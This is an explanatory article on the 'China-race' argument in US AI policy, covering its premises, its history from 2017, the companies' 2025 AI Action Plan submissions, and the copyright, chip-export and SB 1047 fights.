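# The China-race argument in fights over restricting American AI developers

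## What the China-race argument says and where it came from

The China-race argument is the claim that lawmakers should reject a limit on American developers of artificial intelligence (AI) because it would let China take or extend a lead. Executives, investors and politicians in the United States have used the argument since the late 2010s, first against privacy and antitrust law and later against AI safety rules. It also bears on a more drastic proposal to move development of the most capable models from competing companies to a single government-backed project.

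Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), made an early version of the argument to the Senate on April 10, 2018. He was testifying about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked which changes in the law would help and which would not. According to the hearing record, Zuckerberg said it was worth considering plain explanations of how a company uses data, full control for users, and room for innovation. As an example of the last, he said companies should get special consent for face recognition, but American firms had to be able to innovate there "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

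### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The United States and China are competing for a lead in AI.
2. Losing that lead would be very harmful.
3. The proposed limit would slow American developers.
4. It would not slow Chinese developers equally.
5. Lawmakers should therefore reject the limit.

A "lead" over China can mean a lead in capability or in market share. It usually refers to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and to the frontier developers that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The natural measure of that lead is the capability gap, or how many months the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. But according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, David Sacks, as White House AI czar, described winning as the world running on American rather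 than Chinese technology, which is a matter of market share. A testing rule that delayed a new model by two months would shrink the capability gap but might not affect exports.

How much harm losing the race would do depends on what AI becomes. If AI is one more important industry, the loser mainly gives up money and some military edge. Stronger versions of the argument assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans across most intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability in nearly every field. They hold that the first country to build it gains an advantage that no rival can undo. Transformer reports that this idea became popular in Washington policy circles after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

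Whether a limit would slow American developers is an empirical question that depends on the particular rule, though speakers often assume that rules in general would. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes that assumption in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), arguing that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and speed up investment, much as environmental standards pushed carmakers toward electric vehicles. The argument is a fair warning against assuming that a limit would slow developers, but it is weaker as evidence about AI because much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation.

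The fourth premise looks the safest, because an American statute does not bind a laboratory in Hangzhou, but it leaves out China's own rules. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to register algorithms and undergo security assessments, as Abiri notes, although Beijing dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft. The premise would also fail if a treaty limited both countries and each could verify the other's compliance.

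Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion does not follow without a further judgment. Suppose that a limit raises the probability of China taking the lead by *p*, that a Chinese lead would do harm *H*, and that the limit brings a benefit *B*, such as fewer accidents or less misuse. The case for rejecting the limit then succeeds only if

*p* × *H* > *B*.

When *H* is the end of the free world, a tiny *p* is enough, so people can use the argument even against mild rules. Opponents can reply that if careless development could also end in catastrophe, *B* becomes enormous too. People who skip this comparison hold what Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri also doubts that a lead lasts long enough to justify giving up oversight, because rivals copy software quickly.

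### The premise about private competition

People who make the argument also assume, though they seldom say so, that competing private companies are America's best means of staying ahead. In most fights they have no reason to state this assumption, because lawmakers are deciding whether to impose a new rule on the companies and nobody proposes to replace them.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, stated the argument in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. It urges governments to let big AI companies build "as fast and aggressively as they can", but not to grant them a protected cartel "insulated from market competition". *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023), a page on the firm's site from the same month, says the free market should determine AI's future.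 Andreessen's version of the argument therefore counts against both safety rules and government-made monopolies.

People dispute this premise when they debate a consolidated project, meaning one government-backed organization that takes over or absorbs frontier AI development from competing companies. An allied project is a consolidated project that the United States runs jointly with friendly countries, without China. Someone who believes that the race is real and that losing it would be a disaster may decide that pooling chips, researchers and secrets would make winning more likely than relying on five rival companies. Another person with the same beliefs may answer that competition produced the American lead and that a monopoly would squander it. The premises about China do not settle which of them is right. Soft nationalization is a middle position in which the government controls companies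 through contracts, security rules and orders but does not own them.

### A ladder of restrictions

How much a limit slows developers depends on how strict it is, and American proposals vary widely. The mildest require disclosure, such as publishing safety policies or reporting serious incidents, which takes staff time but doesn't delay any model. Testing requirements go further, because a slow or failed test can delay a release. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required safety tests on powerful models. Under licensing, a developer needs permission in advance, and officials can refuse it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, recommended licensing AI systems above a certain level of capability (Fortune 2023).

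In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training more capable AI models. That July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee that a pause would hand power to adversaries who did not share American values. Abiri, who quotes the testimony, points out that Amodei warned in the same statement of grave threats to national security from AI within two to three years. So a person can think AI is dangerous and still use the China-race argument against a pause.

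The most severe restriction is exclusivity, a rule that only the consolidated project may train frontier AI. It amounts to an indefinite pause for every other frontier developer.

This ranking measures what an individual company loses, which can differ from what the country loses. Disclosure, testing, licensing and a pause all burden every American developer they cover. Exclusivity shuts out most developers but could speed up the one organization that remains, if the others' chips and staff move there. Companies therefore have most reason to fear exclusivity, but it is also the easiest of these restrictions for supporters to present as a way to beat China.

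### From Beijing's plan to Andreessen's essay

American fear of losing an AI race to China dates from 2017, when China's State Council, its cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes the plan's description of AI as "a new focus of international competition". The council wanted China to be the world's primary leader in AI by 2030, with an industry worth $150 billion, and it listed a lack of high-end chips among the country's weaknesses. A Chinese government document therefore supports the first premise. But an industrial target set thirteen years ahead is different from a race to build superintelligence, and whether Beijing has ever joined such a race is a separate question.

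In Washington, the plan became a reason to spend money. The defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS ran a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that ranked the technological contest equal to or above the space race. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

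With Zuckerberg's testimony, China became a reason not to regulate. A press photographer at the hearing photographed his private notes, which included a blunter answer in case a senator asked about breaking up his company: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, reproduced the notes in its 2023 study *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, which follows the argument through the four years after the hearing.

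The argument came up mainly in fights over antitrust. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said that Americans who worried about the size of technology companies should remember that China was not going to break up its own. Two years later members of Congress introduced a group of bills to restrain the largest platforms. The CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, responded with a white paper on national security. It argued, among other things, that a bill against large acquisitions would restrict American firms but not their foreign rivals, which closely matches the fourth premise. Twelve former security officials made similar points in a letter. *Politico* then found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or otherwise linked to the big technology companies.

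President Biden's July 2021 executive order on competition rejected this reasoning, stating that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home, not tolerance of domestic monopolies. Beijing had also begun to fine its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent, which weakened the lobbyists' case, although the fines did not contradict Sandberg's narrower prediction about breakups. Congress passed none of the bills that the white paper attacked, but the China argument may not have been the reason. The CCIA had also warned about cybersecurity, foreign misinformation and police access to data, and the companies had many other ways to lobby.

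In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce made the same argument against a proposed federal privacy act, saying it could weaken American companies in a global race with China over AI. AI Now replies that it is wrong to portray China as having no data rules, because the country had by then passed a growing number of them. But AI Now is careful not to vouch for how well China enforces those rules, and whether Chinese companies were really less restricted would depend on enforcement.

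Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the commission gave the race official standing. Its final report in 2021 warned that China's plans, resources and progress "should concern all Americans". It mostly recommended that the state do more. It wanted more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter export controls (government limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or models abroad). After the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt and its former director continued its work at the privately funded Special Competitive Studies Project. The Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls on chips for China in October 2022.

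Andreessen's 2023 essay started from the same rivalry but drew the opposite lesson about government. It described the "single greatest risk" as China winning global dominance in AI and the West failing to, and it closed, as Fortune reported, with the words "We win, they lose." Its main target was the case for AI safety regulation, which had gained support since ChatGPT. Mollman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*, relays Andreessen's account of how the China argument affected officials. He said that people in government began these conversations hating the technology companies and wanting to damage them, but once China came up, the "exact same person" would say that American AI companies had to succeed. Andreessen is an interested party, and in telling this story on a podcast he named no official and no changed decision. His account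 does show that a leading investor thought mentioning China was effective. Within about a year, Andreessen Horowitz was paying for a campaign website that made the same warning about SB 1047.

### Who spread the argument, and why

*When the Chips are Down*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, is the fullest study of the argument's history. One of them drew on that research to write the Transformer article, which describes an industry that used the race with China to support several requests. Defense suppliers wanted contracts. The data company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and its chief executive has told a House subcommittee that China was outspending America on AI. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Others wanted lighter regulation, or public help with data centers and energy.

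The article also describes two circles with different ideas of what the race required. The first, influential under Biden, included Schmidt's project, Anthropic, the foundation Open Philanthropy, and the research centers CSET and RAND. Many in it believed that AGI was close and that America should cut off China's supply of chips. The second, around Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel, gained posts and influence under Trump, and favored deregulation and selling American technology as widely as possible. Nvidia, which makes the chips, and Amodei both invoke the race but disagree about whether to sell China the hardware. Nvidia has said that America wins by sharing its technology, while Amodei has said that China could overtake America militarily if it builds powerful AI first.

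The AI Now Institute's findings broadly agree with this. Its 2023 study concluded that the race argument had grown from an occasional talking point into an established position with its own institutions, and that companies used it to oppose antitrust and privacy law and to argue for public funding. In 2025 the institute found the emphasis shifting from resisting rules toward winning investment, subsidies and other state support. That year OpenAI brought up China in every proposal of its submission on the federal AI Action Plan, and Google used its submission to ask for federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. AI Now adds that the race had come to hurt some firms as well as help them, since export controls closed a large market to Nvidia and Oracle.

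Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in an earlier paper, from 2025, concluding that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). In a longer passage reprinted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that many of the prominent promoters stand to gain from this story through investments, permissive rules or influence.

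Chinese leaders also talk about competition in AI. Abiri cites Xi Jinping's 2018 instruction to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, and sees a version of the Regulation Sacrifice in Beijing too. Ó hÉigeartaigh attributes only the stronger story, a race to superintelligence, to Americans. The race argument also did not come from industry alone. A literature review by He and Heeks on the "AI cold war" narrative found that state actors and policy pundits largely shaped it because they saw AI as a military and ideological asset. Some criticisms of the narrative covered in the review concern the commercial interests of technology firms and defense contractors.

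Some of the people who use the argument plainly believe it. The Transformer article grants that there are true believers with legitimate concerns, and a participant in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* said that some people on both sides "absolutely see this as a race". Sincerity is hard to judge from outside, and whether someone has money at stake doesn't determine whether they are right about China. People on both sides of the argument also have interests. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which its article lists among the forces behind the export controls. A motive is a good reason to ask for evidence when someone offers none. But whether a consent rule would have put American face recognition behind China's in 2018 depended on what the rule cost and what Chinese firms could do without it, not on Zuckerberg's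 stake in Facebook.

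## The 2025 submissions to the US AI Action Plan

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what a national AI plan should contain, and the leading American developers replied within about a week of one another. Because no particular restriction was up for decision, each company could list the rules it wanted to avoid and the help it wanted. The replies therefore show which requests each company chose to tie to China.

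President Trump's executive order of January 23, 2025, made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for an action plan within 180 days. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, published a request for comments on the plan on February 6 and accepted them until March 15. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, keeps an archive of the responses, *Comments Received in Response to*, which holds 10,068 after the removal of duplicates.

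In their request for submissions, officials asked for actions that would sustain American dominance and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that OSTP's principal deputy director, Lynne Parker, called the request a "first step in securing and advancing American AI dominance". A company that wrote back about beating China was therefore answering in the government's own terms. Its wording is weak evidence of what it would have argued unprompted, but good evidence of which policies it thought it could link to the race.

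### OpenAI's five requests

OpenAI (2025) sent a 15-page letter dated March 13. It opened by claiming that American companies were approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", the target year in Beijing's 2017 plan. Its main evidence was R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January. OpenAI judged R1 to be at best on par with several American models, but took it as a sign that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". The letter did not estimate the capability gap in months.

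The company's first request concerned state laws. It counted 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year. It proposed that developers voluntarily cooperate with a federal office, perhaps a redesigned AI Safety Institute (the Commerce Department unit that tested models), and keep it informed about risks and capabilities. In return, they would get protection from liability, including federal preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. The company argued that China benefits from state laws because they are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. It thus came close to stating the full premise that a limit would not slow Chinese developers equally.

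The figure of 781 is a poor measure of that burden. It counts bills on any subject related to AI, most of which would never become law, while OpenAI wanted relief from one narrow kind of rule. OpenAI's own example was SB 1047, which California's governor had vetoed the year before. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress, and the companies soon began pushing for one.

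OpenAI asked the government to defend fair use, the American legal doctrine that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. It wrote that Chinese developers would have "unfettered access" to data and that, if American companies had no fair use access, "the race for AI is effectively over". It wanted officials to weigh in on pending lawsuits, stop other countries from imposing their copyright rules on American firms, and release more government data.

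In its infrastructure request, OpenAI warned that if the United States moved slowly, hundreds of billions of dollars in global funds would go to projects "backed and shaped by the CCP". It asked for government purchase guarantees, tax credits, loans, a national program for transmission lines, zones with faster permits, and a compact with allies on capital and supply chains. It also suggested using the Defense Production Act, which lets officials move certain orders to the front of the queue, so that data centers would receive gas turbines and transformers sooner.

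OpenAI supported some export controls. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, had sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy advanced American chips. OpenAI proposed keeping the tiers, moving more countries into the top one, removing the caps on computing power there, and continuing to shut China out. It claimed that China would otherwise spread its own AI by pressing countries that needed tools and infrastructure money, as China had done with the telecoms company Huawei.

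Lastly, the company wanted federal agencies to buy AI faster, because China was moving toward "ambitious targets" for using it in administration and the military. This claim appears only in the letter's summary. In the detailed section, the company mainly complained about slow procurement, which would be a problem regardless of China. Security approval took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months by commercial standards.

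OpenAI uses the China-race argument in the strict sense, as a reason to reject a limit on developers, only in its requests on state laws and copyright. In the other three requests, it cites competition with China to ask for public money, government contracts, easier permits and limits on foreign buyers.

### The advantage OpenAI attributed to Beijing

The first strategic advantage OpenAI listed for China was its "ability to quickly marshal resources" as an authoritarian state. It named data, energy, technical talent and the enormous sums needed to build a domestic chip industry. OpenAI concluded that Washington should clear obstacles for private firms and help finance what they build.

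The same premise supports combining American AI efforts into one project, since the government could match Beijing by pooling what rival companies now hold separately. OpenAI's letter partly answers this by calling America's builders, developers and entrepreneurs the country's greatest competitive advantage and listing a free market among the principles of "democratic AI". But it doesn't compare that advantage with China's or give evidence that competition makes up for slower mobilization.

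Some of OpenAI's requests would also have the state direct resources. Priority orders would take turbines from other buyers, and purchase guarantees would put public money behind particular data centers. The company also asked for government-funded models trained on classified data, and for faster approval of the facility clearances AI laboratories need for such work. None of this amounts to public ownership or exclusivity, but it does mean that OpenAI objected much more to rules that constrain developers than to government direction of the economy around them.

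### Anthropic, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz

Anthropic (2025) used the China-race argument to ask for more oversight as well as more support. Its submission, dated March 6, predicted that "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and to build the capacity to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic, for security risks. It said developers like itself "should be required" to run such tests if evidence showed critical risks. Anthropic also used DeepSeek as its example, reporting that R1 had answered most of its questions about making biological weapons, even when the malicious intent was plain.

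Anthropic's submission presented testing requirements, which people usually oppose by pointing to China, as part of the response to China. It made the requirement conditional on evidence that the government could not yet gather. *America crafts an AI action plan*, a column in the newsletter Platformer, compared the approach to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter. On that reading, Anthropic described AI risk as a national security issue because the administration would not listen to any other argument. The column's author disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic. The submission also requested tighter chip controls, better security at the laboratories, and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, all of which fit an ordinary race argument. Anthropic warned that without the power, developers might move their work to authoritarian countries that offered cheap energy.

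Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) asked for much the same legal changes as OpenAI, in a calmer tone. Google wanted federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, copyright exceptions that would let companies train on publicly available material, and export controls that did not disadvantage American cloud providers. It referred to a "global AI competition" and said the American lead was "not assured", but its sections on those three subjects do not name China. Google evidently did not need to name China to make these requests, at least to an audience that already had China in mind. It did mention China in a passage on patents, noting that US patents granted to Chinese entities had risen by more than 30% in a year and warning that foreign owners could use wrongly granted patents to block American work.

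Meta focused on its open models, which anyone can download and modify. In a submission it shared with Platformer, Meta called them "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China" and said that export controls on them would let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard. According to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, Meta also wanted federal agencies to use open models wherever possible and the president to issue an executive order declaring that training on public data is fair use.

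Open release makes this version of the argument harder to defend because Chinese developers can also download the models. Platformer pointed out that researchers had used Meta's Llama to build applications for the Chinese military, a fact Meta did not mention. Meta's claim may still hold if the lead that matters is in market share, since foreign companies that build on Llama are not building on DeepSeek, but it is much weaker if the aim is to keep capabilities away from China.

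Andreessen Horowitz argued on behalf of startups. *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), the firm's summary of its submission, warns that rules favoring large companies could mean surrendering America's leadership, "particularly" to China. The firm wanted the federal government to take charge of regulating AI models and the states to police harmful conduct. It also wanted the law to punish harmful uses without setting rules for how developers build. It reasoned that a reporting requirement burdens a startup with no lawyer on staff more than it burdens a large company.

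The firm also asked for a public institute that would give startups and researchers computing power and data, and for programs to train workers who label data for AI. It said the Chinese government had already funded such training, to the benefit of Chinese companies, so it was willing to follow China's example when that meant a subsidy. It called startups the "vanguard" of American technology, which would count against a consolidated project, but the summary supports this claim with historical examples and doesn't compare startups with state-led efforts.

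### The comments in bulk

The fullest study of the replies comes from Harvard. For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 submissions closely and used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to classify all 10,068. The model sorted each author into Big Tech, Small Tech or civil society, and assigned up to two of six outlooks, such as "accelerationist", "safety advocate" or "national security hawk". The researchers discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. Of the 9,583 that remained, 16 came from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech and 9,318 from civil society. In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on the author type about 99% of the time and on the outlook about 85%.

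An analysis of the submissions found that the technology industry broadly supports American leadership and light regulation but disagrees about much else. OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and the venture capital firms mostly pressed for speed, while IBM and Microsoft put more weight on trust and voluntary standards. Advocacy for safety was rare, with Anthropic the main exception. Civil rights groups and other advocates asked for audits, legal redress and public accountability.

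The study's results do not show how common the China-race argument was. Its instructions to the model list "compete with China" as a typical accelerationist phrase but classify talk of a global AI race as hawkish, so a comment opposing regulation because of China could receive either label or both. The civil society group also mixes private individuals with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, JPMorgan and the trade associations. The paper misquotes its sources at least once, reporting Anthropic's warning as being that the theft of a model could "collapse" the export control regime, when Anthropic wrote "significantly harm".

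The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, examined only the roughly 755 comments from organizations, not those from individuals. It found that some fully supported the administration's emphasis on innovation, while others asked for stronger federal safeguards. The analysis usefully compares the comments with the finished plan, but it gives no counts for its themes, so it is an informed interpretation.

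In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) similarly compared the letters with the plan, but by computer, using word counts and topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Individuals wrote mostly about AI's effect on their lives, while other groups wrote more about its development. The plan mainly reflected private-sector concerns about security, policy and development.

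*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 comments on 40 federal consultations about AI, a wider set than the Action Plan alone. Businesses cited less evidence of every type than other groups did, even after adjusting for comment length, and civil society organizations cited each type two to three times as often. Citation counts do not show whether claims are true, and the researchers did not examine how commenters used their sources. But the pattern matches the copyright section of OpenAI's submission, where the company wrote that there was "little doubt" about Chinese developers' access to data without citing any evidence.

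### What the White House granted

The White House published its plan, *Winning the AI Race*, on July 23, 2025. The IAPP notes that the plan is advice to agencies and has no legal force. Three executive orders signed alongside it are binding on agencies. Two of these orders, on data center permits and exports of American AI, answered requests the companies had made.

| Request | Who made it | Result in July 2025 |
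|---|---|---|
| Federal preemption of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | No preemption; agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds |
| A clear right to train on copyrighted works | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Nothing in the plan |
| More power and faster permits | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Supported, with an executive order on permits |
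| Support for open models | Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Supported |
| Government testing of models for security risks | Anthropic; OpenAI on a voluntary basis | Support for evaluations; no required tests |
| Help selling American AI abroad | OpenAI, Google | Supported, with an executive order |
| Tighter chip controls on China | Anthropic | Support for aligning controls with allies; chip sales to China continued |

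Most companies could find something to like in the plan. Joel Kaplan of Meta praised it on television and called such plans vital to staying ahead of China, according to Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares*. Anthropic said in *Thoughts on America’s AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations reflected its own submission, but that the country still needed strict export controls and transparency standards for developers. The export order led to a further program to promote "full-stack" packages of American AI abroad, and in October 2025 the Commerce Department asked in a Federal Register notice (2025) how it should choose the packages.

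The overlap does not show that the submissions, let alone their remarks about China, caused the plan. Trump had ordered a policy of dominance before anyone sent a submission. In February Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and in March Platformer predicted that the platforms would get much of what they wanted. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule matching one group's wishes does not by itself prove regulatory capture. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules in which roughly two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

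The requests that failed are more informative, because the companies met some resistance there when they invoked China. After Congress dropped a proposed moratorium on state laws from a budget bill, the White House threatened to withhold discretionary funds over such laws, which was about as far as it could go without legislation. On copyright and chips, the companies faced organized opponents, and both sides of the chip dispute used the China argument.

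### The copyright argument

OpenAI's claim that losing fair use would end the race conflates the legal right to use works without payment with access to the works at all. A company without fair use could still buy licenses. More than 400 Hollywood figures, including Ben Stiller and Cynthia Erivo, argued in their own submission that AI companies could negotiate, as every other industry does. American developers would have to pay for licenses, spend time negotiating them and do without works whose owners refused. OpenAI did not estimate any of these burdens. Platformer thought some uses might well be fair, but called it absurd to suggest that America would immediately lose to China if its companies had to pay.

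The argument is stronger where it questions how much the rule would help creators. OpenAI wrote that Chinese developers probably had the same data already, so a strict American rule would hurt American laboratories while giving creators little protection. If Chinese companies train on a novel regardless of what American courts decide, the novelist cannot keep it out of AI by winning a lawsuit in New York. But American firms could still pay the novelist, which is a large part of what the creators were asking for.

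Some support came from outside the industry. The law professor Matthew Sag told OSTP in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* (2025) that fair use covers training under existing precedent, and that the government must be ready to act if the courts ruled otherwise. Members of the public who commented mostly disagreed. The IAPP found that nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented raised the risk of copyright infringement. Some of these comments came from organized campaigns. Tran and colleagues reproduce two near-identical comments, one from an artist and one from the owner of a small animation business, objecting to the "special carve outs" that OpenAI and Google wanted.

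The plan did not mention copyright, but Trump took the companies' side in his speech presenting it. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*, he suggested that strictly enforcing copyright on AI training would hinder American companies competing with China, and said nobody could run a successful AI program if "every single article, book" required payment. The China-race argument persuaded the president, or at least suited him, but it produced no policy. One reason may be that Trump could do little on his own. Meta had asked for an executive order, but an order cannot amend the Copyright Act, and judges were already hearing the copyright cases.

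Two of those judges, both in the federal court in San Francisco, had ruled the month before. William Alsup found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not, and the company later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to their market, but he wrote that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. He also called the idea that losing such cases would stop the technology ridiculous, since companies expecting enormous revenues would find a way to pay. His reasoning gives grounds to doubt that the limit would seriously slow American developers. Rulings by individual trial judges do not bind other courts, so the appeals courts, the Supreme Court or Congress would have to settle the question nationally.

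Anthropic's settlement is also some evidence that a frontier developer can pay authors a large sum, in this case $1.5 billion, and remain competitive. But the settlement paid for past piracy, not a license to train, so it does not show what a general licensing rule would cost.

### One race, opposite demands on chips

Anthropic wanted tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips, starting with the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to stay within American limits. Anthropic wrote that the H20 is weaker than Nvidia's H100 for the initial training of a model but excels at generating text. This makes it good for part of training as well, because newer training methods have a model produce large numbers of answers and then reward the good ones.

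Anthropic's other requests were aimed at smuggling. Under the Diffusion Rule, a buyer in a middle-tier country could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a license review. Anthropic wanted a lower threshold. It also wanted countries at high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the US government before they hosted data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. Finally, it asked for more money for the agency that enforces the export controls.

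Nvidia also cited competition with China, but to argue against chip controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei in May 2025 that the controls had failed because they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. On this view, America loses sales and influence under a ban, and Huawei gains the customers. Chip controls restrict a supplier rather than AI developers, so Nvidia's argument falls just outside the China-race argument as defined here. It similarly holds that the government should lift a limit on an American company because the limit helps Chinese rivals.

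Government policy has shifted between these positions but has moved toward Nvidia's overall. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for H20 sales to China, much as Anthropic had asked. In May, according to Winston & Strawn's *US Asks for Input to Shape Global AI Strategy* (2025), the administration announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. In July the administration reversed its position on the H20, and in August it agreed to license sales by Nvidia and its competitor AMD in exchange for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. The Commerce Department wrote the change into its rules the next month. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded at Davos by comparing such sales to selling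 nuclear weapons to North Korea.

Commentators disagreed about which side the Action Plan had taken. The IAPP thought it went further on export controls than most commenters had asked. *The Daily Dish*, published by the center-right American Action Forum, described a move away from overreliance on restrictions and toward spreading American chips, systems and standards abroad. The White House had backed both closer enforcement and more exports, which left the treatment of each chip to later bargaining. Olson (2025), in *The White House’s AI Plan Is a Gift to Big Tech*, called the plan a highly optimistic bet that America could stay ahead while still selling advanced chips to China.

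Both camps also cite DeepSeek. Fist, in testimony to the House Science Committee, quoted DeepSeek's founder as saying that its problem had never been money but "the embargo on high-end chips". Fist called the controls the main, and perhaps only, obstacle to China reaching parity. The American Action Forum answers that DeepSeek succeeded despite the controls, by building on models that others had developed. The two claims are compatible, since R1 could be good and still have come later, or served fewer users, than it would have with unlimited chips. The founder had no obvious reason to flatter American policy, so his remark is strong evidence that the controls hurt in the short run, but it has little bearing on Huang's longer-term claim.

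That claim depends on how quickly Huawei and other Chinese firms can replace Nvidia's products. If they need many years, every chip withheld reduces the computing power available to Chinese developers while the most important models are being built. Those years would be decisive if powerful AI arrives by 2026 or 2027, as Anthropic expects. If Chinese firms need only two or three years, the controls delay them briefly, and Nvidia may permanently lose the market. The companies also define a lead differently, Anthropic by capability and Nvidia by whose hardware the world uses. Both have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese models and Nvidia wants the sales. Since August 2025, the government has also had a share of the revenue to consider.

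## State AI laws and the campaign for federal preemption

The fight over state AI laws began in California in 2024, and OpenAI, Google and Meta joined it in 2025 when they asked the White House for federal preemption. Opponents of state laws have warned about China at almost every stage. They got a veto in California but have not persuaded Congress to override state laws.

### California's SB 1047

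Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a scale that no released model was then known to have reached. A developer would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, and assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack doing $500 million in damage. The bill also required yearly outside audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. The state attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules, but no official would have approved models in advance.

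Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their assembly members about the state's AI bill, SB 1047. According to Transformer, the site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI argued that the bill could harm national security by driving advanced research abroad, according to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of company positions. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, mainly as a burden on innovation. But Anthropic, after winning amendments, told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said California should probably pass it. All five developers faced the same Chinese competitors, so that rivalry alone cannot explain their different positions.

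The website's warning would come true only if the bill drove developers away or delayed their models. Wiener pointed out that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it trained its models. A company that moved to Texas or abroad would still be covered unless it gave up its Californian customers. Delay was possible, but the largest developers had already promised governments that they would run similar tests. The warning was more plausible for open models. A developer that feared lawsuits over what others did with its model might stop releasing models openly, and users might then turn to Chinese ones.

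Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. His veto message did not mention China. He objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also said it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and was based on too little evidence about how AI was developing.

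Newsom also had economic reasons. He noted in the message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and earlier that month he had said he worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers. Nancy Pelosi and several other members of Congress from his party had opposed the bill. Fear of losing ground to competitors may well have influenced him, but he was defending California's position.

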